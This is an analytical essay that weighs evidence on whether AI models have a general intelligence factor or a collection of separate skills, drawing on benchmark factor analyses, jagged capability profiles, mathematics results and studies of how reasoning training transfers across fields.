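Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 kinds of problem, such as detecting sarcasm or tracking objects that people swap. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which was related to model size and accounted for 72% of the variation the problems had in common.

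Kearns then built a model with two changes, allowing size to affect each ability directly and assuming that scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve, slowly at the bottom and top and quickly in the middle. The dominant factor disappeared, and three factors now accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The largest covered simple counting and reading, and the next covered tasks such as logical deduction and understanding jokes. The smallest covered multi-step problems and appeared mainly in the largest models. Kearns concluded that the general factor was an illusion.

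The detailed results don't support that conclusion. Kearns also tried a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and it split the variation almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve broke up the dominant factor, and including size made hardly any difference. When Kearns subtracted the effect of size from the scores directly, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, about the level psychologists find in people.

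Kearns's method predicted scores on unseen problems better than Ruan and colleagues' method in 12 of 19 cases, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant.

The number of parameters is also an incomplete measure of scale, because models of similar size can be trained on very different amounts of text. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. Some of the correlation that remained after Kearns subtracted size may come from such differences in training data.

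Shared training text could produce a general factor too. Companies train on overlapping collections of web pages, books and code, so a company that gathers or filters its text better may improve its models at both law and chemistry. Many public models are also slightly altered copies of one another, and hundreds of copies add little independent evidence. Ilić and Gignac removed 85% of their original sample for this reason, though they got similar results with less strict filters, while Kearns kept almost every model. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers look at, and a company that works hard on one of them usually works on the others.

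The choice of tests also affects the results. Three of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests were sets of factual questions whose scores correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were almost the same test. In Krakauer's data, scores for writing short programs correlated at only 0.04 with scores on a harder test of general knowledge. When he added that test to his five main benchmarks, only nine models had complete scores, and among them the first component accounted for about 62% of the variance.

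Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar gap when they gave ten models visual puzzles like those in IQ tests, which involve completing a pattern of shapes. Scores on the picture version correlated at just 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Ten models is a very small sample, but adding more puzzles of this kind to a set of tests would probably weaken the general factor.

Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks in the same category with pairs in different categories. The two groups had median correlations of 0.68 and 0.79, so a benchmark's subject seems to matter less than one might expect. But Epoch AI warns that both figures depend on which models companies chose to test and how much those models differed in date and computing power.

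### Why larger models do better at everything

A general factor that tracks model size may still be real. If larger models are better at nearly everything, they do have something general, and the important question is why size has this effect. On the one-core view, a larger network may run the same general method of learning and reasoning more effectively, while on the many-tools view it has room for more tools.

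The second explanation can produce an even stronger general factor than Thomson's. Suppose a small model has learned the 1,000 skills that text requires most often, a medium one the first 2,000 and a large one the first 4,000, as in the quantization model of scaling. If every test draws on a large random sample of skills, each larger model will beat the smaller ones on every test. The correlations between tests will be close to 1, even though each skill is separate, because a larger model has every skill that a smaller one has. The correlations can be weaker in Thomson's model because two people can be strong in different elements.

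The strong correlations that studies find between models' scores count against one version of the many-tools view, in which companies must develop each ability separately and success in one field has little to do with success in another. If that were true, one company's models would lead in law and another's in programming, and the scores would hardly correlate. But the correlations don't prove that progress in one field causes progress in another, because a company that simply spends more on everything could also produce correlated scores.

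A weak general factor would be just as hard to interpret. Nearly all the models in these studies are transformers trained to predict text. If the core is that architecture and training, every company already has it, and differences between models of similar size could come mostly from what each company adds. The general factor would then shrink as the companies caught up with one another, because their models would all have the same core. The fall in Krakauer's figure from 92% to 80% fits both this explanation and his own view that models are becoming collections of specialists.

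Benchmarks also measure what a model can already do, whereas Yudkowsky, like Chollet, conceives of intelligence as how well a system learns. Ilić and Gignac were unsure whether their factor reflected intelligence or merely achievement, meaning skill gained through extensive training, so they called it "artificial general ability". A test of the core would have to measure how quickly different models learn unfamiliar tasks when given the same amount of practice.

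To find out whether improving one ability improves another, researchers have to change a model themselves. They could train two copies of the same model, give one extra practice in a single field, and see whether its scores rise in fields the practice didn't cover.

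## Uneven abilities of frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable that companies have released, can solve research problems in mathematics but may miscount the coffee mugs in a photograph. A system has a jagged profile when it is very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find similar or easier. An average score can hide this. If one model scores 80% on each of ten tests and another scores 100% on eight and zero on two, their averages are equal, but only the second is jagged. A general factor can also hide jaggedness if all the models have the same weak spot.

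If general intelligence is many accumulated tools, we should expect uneven abilities, because a system has only the tools its training happened to give it. Unevenness is harder to explain if intelligence is one core architecture, since a system that excels at hard problems should also manage easy ones.

The term "jagged" goes back to a 2023 working paper in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier" between the tasks AI could do and those it could not. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) credits Karpathy with the related phrase "jagged intelligence", which Karpathy used in 2024.

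### The experiment with consultants

Dell'Acqua's team ran the first well-known controlled experiment on the subject, with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with access to GPT-4, or with access to GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it well.

About half of the consultants did 18 small tasks for an imaginary shoe company, such as proposing a new product and writing a press release for it. Those with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher.

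The rest of the consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet alone seemed to give a clear answer, but details in the interviews pointed to a different one. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants got it right, compared with 60% and 70% in the two groups with GPT-4.

The experiment is good evidence that professionals could not easily tell which tasks GPT-4 would do well. It is weaker evidence about GPT-4's own abilities, because it measured people using the model, some of whom may have trusted it too much. The researchers also designed the second task so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong, so the result doesn't show how much of a consultant's work was beyond GPT-4's abilities.

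Three years later, Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers on that experiment, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a range of difficult projects. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) found that its weaknesses were no longer mainly simple errors. He asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It built a website on the 35 major works, and he found no major mistakes in it. But the first version was dull, the second was a childish game, and Mollick had to point out both problems. He wasn't sure whether this was a weakness in the AI, a difference in taste or his own failure to explain what he wanted.

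Benchmark scores are more precise, but they don't directly show which of a model's abilities are stronger. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, which include 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The model may be worse at automation than at mathematics, or AutomationBench may be a harder test. Researchers need a common scale to compare abilities, and they usually measure each one against human performance.

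### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities worth 10 points each. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of factor analysis of human test scores. For each ability, the paper describes tasks like those psychologists give to people. To test long-term memory storage, for example, a tester might ask a model to summarise the ending of a story it read the day before.

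| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **General knowledge** | 8 | 9 |
| **Reading and writing** | 6 | 10 |
| **Mathematics** | 4 | 10 |
| **Reasoning about new problems** | 0 | 7 |
| **Working memory** | 2 | 4 |
| **Storing long-term memories** | 0 | 0 |
| **Retrieving long-term memories** | 4 | 4 |
| **Vision** | 0 | 4 |
| **Hearing** | 0 | 6 |
| **Speed** | 3 | 3 |
| **Total out of 100** | 27 | 57 |

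Both models scored zero for storing memories because their parameters stop changing once training ends, so neither keeps anything from a conversation unless another program saves it. Hendrycks and colleagues call the usual workarounds "capability contortions". For instance, a programmer may paste an entire codebase into each request so that the model's working memory makes up for its lack of long-term memory. The researchers argue that this is expensive, fails on work that builds up over days or weeks, and makes a system look more general than it is.

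The totals depend heavily on how the scores are combined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the weights, the treatment of memory and the rule for combining scores are discretionary. If memory storage didn't count, GPT-5 would have 57 points out of 90, or 63%. If the total were the lowest score for any ability, both models would get zero. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its worst part, which fits taking the lowest score better than the sum they use. They accept that a total can mislead and recommend reporting the whole profile.

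Dividing intelligence into ten parts is not evidence against a single core. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory places a general factor above the broad abilities and more than 80 narrow abilities below them.

Newer models seem to have no official scores, since in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Scoring newer models would require deciding how to treat external memory, which developers now routinely add. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that store notes and retrieve them later, though what they should store and how to keep outdated notes from misleading them are still open questions. A grader could count such notes as long-term memory or as one more contortion.

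### Easy questions and consistent answers

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested models on questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. Kelly's team, at Google, chose the questions as follows:

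1. They wrote questions that most people can answer with common sense or by looking, and that a leading model would look absurd for getting wrong.
2. They kept a question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries.
3. They built a family of four closely related questions around each one they used, which gave 544 questions in 136 families.

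*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given four tries at each question, they could solve every family of questions. But when a model had to answer all four versions of a question correctly every time, the five averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

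The stricter standard is harsh because it requires 16 correct answers, from four tries at each of four questions. If a model gets each answer right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all 16 right only about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The leading models did much better than that, so their mistakes must be concentrated in particular families. Under the same assumption, a person who was right 99% of the time would pass about 85% of the families, roughly the same as these models. A score of 86% is therefore not as bad as it sounds, although people's mistakes may also cluster.

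Kelly and colleagues looked for easy questions that models had failed, so their error rates are a poor measure of how often models fail at easy questions in general. The benchmark is more useful for finding where models fail. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual questions than with text, presumably because more reasoning is little help when a model has misread the picture.

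*HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in vision. Its 2,876 questions, which ordinary people can answer reliably, cover seven kinds of perception, including reading text in images and following moving objects.

### Profiles of workplace abilities

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) compared three Google systems with three from OpenAI. Two language models rated how much each of about 19,500 benchmark questions demanded of 18 mental capabilities, on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers dropped two capabilities on which the ratings disagreed, then merged the other 16 into eight because difficult questions tended to demand several at once. They used the questions each system got right and wrong to work out its level on each of the eight. For example, a system that usually succeeds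 when a question demands planning at level 2 but usually fails at level 3 has a planning ability between 2 and 3.

All six systems had much the same strengths and weaknesses. On average, they scored 5.6 on knowledge of facts and 4.0 on language, but only 2.0 on planning. They scored lowest, at 0.3, on object permanence, which involves keeping track of things that are out of sight. Scores varied much more between capabilities than between systems.

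Some of this shared shape may come from the scales. Prunty and colleagues did not assume that level 3 in planning is as hard as level 3 in language, and they have not yet measured people in the same way. If the raters were stricter about planning, every system and every person would seem bad at it. The raw scores are also much more even than the profiles. The systems correctly answered 59% of the questions that required factual knowledge, 57% of those that required planning and 46% of those that required object permanence. These problems don't affect comparisons between systems on the same capability, which are the more reliable part of the study.

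In some kinds of work, models' strengths differ more between companies. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, gave 30 versions of 19 models open-ended scientific questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature. Each model had to keep producing ideas until one was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one. Scores correlated at 0.76 with scores on a similar test of general creativity, but Anthropic's models did relatively better on the scientific questions and OpenAI's on the general ones. Among the best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics and less well in nanoscience, while a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was strongest in neuroscience.

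### Gans's bridge

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, has a model of why users find AI unreliable even when its average score is good. He pictures the tasks an AI might face as a river and the things it knows as pylons holding up a bridge. Between pylons, the AI has to estimate the answer from the nearest things it knows, which is riskier when the pylons are farther apart.

Suppose the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone who walks across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the span underfoot averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who considers spans over 6 metres unsafe would be wrong to trust the average of 5. They could still use the bridge safely if they could see the pylons and keep to the short spans.

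If the developers then double the number of pylons, the spans become 1 metre and 4 metres long. The average span underfoot falls to 3.4 metres, so this increase in scale makes the bridge safer. It does not make the bridge more even, because the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the long spans.

In the full model, the AI has the right answers at random points along a line of tasks. If a task lies a distance u from the nearest such point on one side and v from the nearest on the other, the expected squared error is uv/(u + v). This is 0.5 in the middle of a 2-metre gap and 2 in the middle of an 8-metre gap. The gap around a user's task is on average twice as long as the average gap, however many such points there are.

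The model clearly explains how jaggedness could survive scaling, but it can't be evidence for the many-tools view, because it assumes something close to that view. In the model, an AI's knowledge consists of separate points, with no general insight that would improve its answers everywhere. The model also places the points at random, whereas developers can look for the longest gaps. Adding one pylon in the middle of each 8-metre span would give spans of 2, 4 and 4 metres, and the average span underfoot would be 3.6 metres. This is almost as good as doubling the number of pylons, and it requires half as many new ones.

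### Other explanations for jagged profiles

One argument for the many-tools view uses jagged profiles. A general ability should help everywhere, so an AI that is superb at one task and poor at an easier one must be relying on something specific to the first. But "easier" here means easier for people. Human vision evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while formal mathematics is a few thousand years old. People therefore find it easy to count mugs and hard to prove theorems, although counting mugs may take more computation. If we ranked tasks by how easy they are for computers, people would look jagged too, as LeCun argued by pointing to how poorly they play chess.

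This explains the contrast between mathematics and vision well, but not why a model answers the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, which is unreliable by any standard. A missing tool doesn't fully explain it either, because a model with no way of counting mugs should rarely get the number right. A model that sometimes gets it right must have some ability that it uses inconsistently, unless it is guessing.

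A system with a strong core and a few missing parts would also have uneven abilities. Henry Molaison, who could form almost no new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on intelligence tests. He would have done very badly on one of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, and a blind person would do badly on another. Neither case shows that human intelligence is a collection of separate tools. Current models' clearest weaknesses are also in memory and vision.

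The similar profiles that Prunty and colleagues found seem to suggest a common mechanism, but they could also arise because the companies train on much the same data. Text is full of facts and arguments but rarely mentions that a cup is still in the cupboard after somebody shuts the door. Any system that learned mainly from text might therefore be better at facts than at keeping track of objects, whether it had one core or many tools.

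*Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested nine models on 255 puzzles that people had written for one another. The models tended to fail on the same puzzles, and all nine failed on 17 of them. When the researchers combined models, the useful extra answers came from a previous-generation model instead of the second-best current one. This suggests that the leading models increasingly share the same gaps. Still, some puzzles are just hard, and people would probably fail on many of the same ones.

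The explanations make different predictions about how the gaps will close.

| Explanation | How gaps should close | Effect of scale alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Many separate tools** | One by one, as training supplies each tool | Fills common gaps first and leaves rare ones |
| **A core with missing parts** | Several together, once developers add the part they need | Does little until the part is there |
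| **People as the yardstick** | In an order unrelated to what people find easy | Raises most abilities but need not make the profile look human |
| **Shared data** | In all companies' models, when the data change | Does little for anything the data leave out |

### How the gaps have closed so far

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, seven of the ten abilities improved. At least 12 of the 30 points gained came from tasks with images or sound, on which GPT-4 had scored zero. That gain looks like the result of adding missing parts. Reading, mathematics and reasoning also improved together, by a total of 17 points, which is what an improvement to a core would produce. But OpenAI changed so much in those two years that separate improvements could have produced the same scores.

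ARC-AGI-3 offers a more direct test of a missing part. In this benchmark, an AI explores unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and has to work out the goal. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing program and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The model was the same in both tests, so it evidently could already solve nearly all of the levels but had been losing its reasoning between requests.

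This is the best evidence so far that an apparently broad weakness in reasoning can come from one missing component. But the preserved reasoning helps only within a task. The Chinese commentary *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (虎嗅网, 2026) notes that Astra invents its own notation for an unfamiliar environment but cannot carry it over to the next task. Long-term memory is still missing, and nobody knows how many other weaknesses adding it would fix.

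Google's newer systems provide better evidence for tools that improve separately. In Prunty and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 in planning, nearly two levels of difficulty above the next-best system, Gemini 3 Flash, at 2.37. Both were also well ahead of the other four systems in combining information and controlling their own work. Yet object permanence remained among their weakest capabilities, and they had little advantage in knowledge or language. If one core had improved, it should have helped more with object permanence, unless the systems lacked suitable data for it.

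The evidence on scale is mixed. In Humanity's First Exam, the worst model solved nearly every family of questions at least once but only 18.6% of them every time, a gap of 80.1 percentage points. The best model's gap was 7.6 points. Stronger models are therefore much more consistent on easy questions, although they differ from weaker ones in training as well as size. On some older tests, larger models even did worse than smaller ones.

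Mathur and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about creativity because the strongest models produced many ideas for some questions and few for others, while weak models produced few for all of them. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the creativity test has no maximum score. If a model's output doubles on every question, from 2 ideas to 4 on one and from 10 to 20 on another, the range doubles from 8 to 16 but the ratio between the questions stays the same. In Gans's bridge, the spans shrink but also keep their proportions.

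The best case for a core is that models can already do nearly all of these easy tasks some of the time, that their largest weaknesses are in perception and memory, and that preserving a model's own reasoning was enough to fix most of its failures on one difficult test. Yudkowsky's version of the view doesn't require equal ability across tasks, because a mind that is excellent at learning would still be bad at anything it had no chance to learn. But defenders of a core could explain away almost any weakness as a missing part. If developers have to add a separate part for every kind of task, the result is a collection of tools.

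The best argument for many tools is that models also have gaps within abilities they plainly possess. Astra can see but still misreads some simple pictures, and Fable 5.2 can write but did not notice that its website was boring. Google's systems also improved at some tasks and not others, as a collection of tools would be expected to. The argument would be stronger if training a model on one weakness, such as tracking hidden objects, improved only that ability.

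## Mathematics and the spread of reasoning gains

Between 2024 and 2026, AI companies trained language models heavily on mathematics, and the models went from struggling with school competitions to proving theorems that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove. This comes close to an experiment on whether improving one ability improves others. If reasoning is a core ability, the models should also have become better at medicine and office work, but if they acquire separate tools, they should have improved only in the fields that companies also trained them for.

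### One step of reasoning training

Companies make reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a full recipe four months later. One step of its training works like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, each with its reasoning and a final answer. Suppose it writes eight.
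2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.
3. The program subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The right attempts get (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or 1.73, and the wrong ones get −0.58.
4. Training adjusts the model's settings in proportion to these numbers. Every token in a right attempt becomes slightly more likely, and every token in a wrong attempt slightly less likely.

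Suppose that both right attempts and one wrong one went back to check an earlier line. Checking gets a total push of 2 × 1.73 − 0.58, or about 2.9. Not checking gets about −2.9, because the five attempts that didn't check were all wrong. After thousands of such steps, the model checks its work much more often, although nobody told it to, and its answers get longer. When DeepSeek trained a model this way without first training it on worked solutions, its score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

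If all eight attempts are wrong, every number in step 3 is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, which is probably why it worked so well only after years of progress in pretraining.

Step 4 rewards everything in a successful attempt, so it strengthens both general habits and specialised tricks. Checking an earlier line is as useful for a contract as for an equation, but a trick for factorising polynomials is little use outside mathematics. The method could therefore produce a general skill, a large stock of mathematical tools, or some of each.

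### From specialised provers to general models

In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, using a language model to suggest extra points and lines to draw and a separate program to work out what followed from them. AlphaProof handled algebra and number theory by combining a language model with AlphaZero's method of search and self-improvement. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

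Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, OpenAI and Google each scored 35 points, enough for gold. Their language models read the problems and wrote proofs in ordinary English within the time limit. OpenAI's model had no internet access or coding tools. Alexander Wei of OpenAI, quoted in Analytics Insight, credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation while answering, rather than a "narrow, task-specific methodology".

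These models were general, but they had been trained on mathematics. Google said that it had trained its version of Gemini further on theorem-proving data and given it a collection of good solutions and tips on how to approach Olympiad problems. The change from 2024 to 2025 therefore resembles the earlier one in machine translation, where a general model replaced a specialised system after learning much of the same content.

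### The results of 2026

Tier 4 is the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its problems, condensing a few weeks of research into each question, and a program can check the answers. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 97.6% for the new model.

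Part of this rise came from repairs to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the group corrected 12 problems and removed seven in June 2026, leaving 43. If all 19 had wrong official answers, a perfect solver would have scored only 62% on the original 50, so GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was better than it looks. Two of the remaining problems are public, so Astra was scored on the other 41 and solved 40 of them, or 97.6%.

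OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old version, so its models may have had an unfair advantage. But GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen (55%) than on the others (25%), so there was no sign of an advantage at that stage. Astra also solved the last problem that no model had solved. In *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, henry (2026) reports that Jay Pantone, who wrote the problem, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but Astra's solution was quite close to the intended one.

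A week after announcing Astra, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven on which the Clay Mathematics Institute had put a prize of a million dollars. The proof shows that the standard equations for fluids can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how an internal model, considerably more capable than Astra and still in training, found it:

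1. Researchers gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, all running on the same model. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.
2. About 100 agents solved a related problem, on fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.
3. The researchers used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.
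4. A group of about 10,000 agents completed the proof 88 hours after the start. Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, which would cost $6.5 million at Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. The agents did the mathematics, though people chose where to direct the effort.

The results that OpenAI released on 6 October needed far less computation. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to the same internal model and puts the average at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports 722 papers in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems tried.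 If each group counts as one success, the model succeeded on roughly one problem in eleven.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced in collaboration with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how far the number of primes can stray from a simple estimate. Alpöge started in an easier setting, then steered the search towards another where he hoped to combine two ideas. By his account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Claude made a key suggestion near the end. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, which independent mathematicians verified with several proof-checkers (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Nobody has a readable version. Alpöge's attempt at one passed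 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

None of these systems was built specifically to prove theorems, as AlphaProof was. Astra is a commercial product that also writes software and fills in forms. OpenAI described the internal model as exceptional on its benchmarks "including mathematics", and it had called the model behind an earlier result on a 1946 geometry problem a general-purpose reasoning model. But neither company has published how much of its training consisted of mathematics, so models with general designs may still have had specialized training.

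Even within mathematics, the gains were uneven. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AIs 68 open problems, chosen for interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 for each. Astra solved two. The Navier–Stokes effort would have cost more than 20,000 times that budget, so the score is not an upper limit. But it shows that many other problems were still hard for AIs to solve after one research-level test had been saturated.

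### What rose with mathematics

The first reasoning models gave some evidence that gains spread beyond mathematics. When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it reported that the model beat the earlier GPT-4o in 54 of 57 subjects on a broad exam that includes law and history. People who compared answers strongly preferred o1-preview's to GPT-4o's in mathematics, programming and data analysis, but they did not prefer them for personal writing and editing.

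OpenAI's tables for Astra allow a similar comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column gives the share of the gap between Sol's score and 100% that Astra closed, since a ten-point gain is worth more near the top of a scale.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FrontierMath Tier 4** (mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 86% |
| **SRE-Bench** (analysing software without its source code) | 55.9% | 88.0% | 73% |
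| **Terminal-Bench Science** (scientific computing) | 22.4% | 64.6% | 54% |
| **AutomationBench** (professional work) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 28% |
| **HealthBench Professional** (medicine) | 60.5% | 63.4% | 7% |
| **DeepSWE** (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 5% |
| **LifeSciBench** (life science) | 59.9% | 60.3% | 1% |

Scores rose in other fields besides mathematics, but barely in medicine and life science. The large gains are mostly in work where a program can check whether the model succeeded. DeepSWE seems to be an exception, because it did not show a large gain even though tests can check software. The leading models may have been running into some limit of the benchmark, since Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8% on it. OpenAI attributes part of Astra's improvement in professional work to "targeted training for professional environments", so that part can hardly be attributed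 to mathematical skill spreading by itself.

Broad indices also changed less than mathematics scores. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 61 on the index in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). On Epoch AI's index, Astra scored 166 and Sol 162. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

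Epoch AI also tested whether models could do its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and conclude that six models could not yet take over the work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch AI tested in November, including the two in the title, met the standard for an employee. By then AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. If a single reasoning ability was enough for that proof, it should have brought models closer to doing the staff's work, unless that work depends on something quite different, such as judgment about what readers want.

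METR measures AI progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In July 2025, METR compared several fields and found that horizons for mathematics, programming and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, but were growing at a similar rate. Self-driving was improving much more slowly.

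In November 2026, METR estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that models' time horizon on largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best public models had reached 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, which counts against the view that they improve only where answers can be checked.

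### Experiments on transfer

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (July 2025), by Maggie Huan and colleagues, tries to isolate the effect of mathematics training, because companies change many things between releases. It first compares more than 20 open reasoning models with the models they came from. For each, it divides the relative gain in other fields by the relative gain in mathematics. If a model's mathematics score rises from 40 to 60 (a gain of 50%) and its score in other fields rises from 50 to 55 (10%), the ratio is 0.2. Most models that had improved at mathematics transferred little of the gain to other fields, and some got worse in those fields.

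In a controlled experiment, researchers trained copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics only. One copy learned by imitating written solutions, and another by reinforcement learning on whether its answers were right. The reinforcement learning copy also improved in other fields, while the imitation copy often lost general abilities. Imitation changed the model's internal activity and word choice much more than reinforcement learning did, even on text unrelated to mathematics. Transfer therefore depended heavily on how the model learned, which mathematics scores alone would not show.

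How far the benefit spreads also depends on what a model learned in pretraining. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (June 2025) applied reinforcement learning to 92,000 problems in six fields. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved readily when the training came from other fields. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved much only when models were trained on those tasks. The researchers attribute the difference to pretraining, which had included far more of the first three fields.

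Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue tested this idea directly in December 2025 by controlling all of a small model's training data, from pretraining onwards. They used arithmetic problems with the same structure but different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Gains from reinforcement learning in one setting carried over to another if about 1% of the pretraining data came from the second, but not if almost none did.

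Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches models new reasoning. Yang Yue and colleagues (April 2025) let models try each problem hundreds of times. Reasoning models did better on a single try, but with enough tries the original models solved more problems, which suggests that training made the models more reliable at using methods they already had. NVIDIA researchers replied the following month that much longer training produced solutions the original model never found.

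Rulin Shao and colleagues (June 2025) trained an older Qwen model with random rewards, and its score on a standard mathematics test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they used rewards for correct answers. Random rewards did not work on other model families. Many transfer studies use Qwen, so part of the improvement they report may be specific to it.

### A skill that spread, or fields trained separately

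On one reading of this evidence, companies found a general skill of reasoning at length, and it carried over from mathematics to other subjects. The controlled experiments support this reading better than the product releases do. A model trained only on mathematics, with the right method, also improves at some other tasks, and purely mathematical tools would not produce those gains.

The other reading is that each field with checkable answers received heavy training of its own. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), a podcaster who interviews many AI researchers, described a supply chain of companies building practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this approach would make little sense if models were close to learning as people do, since an employee doesn't need a special training environment for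 every piece of software.

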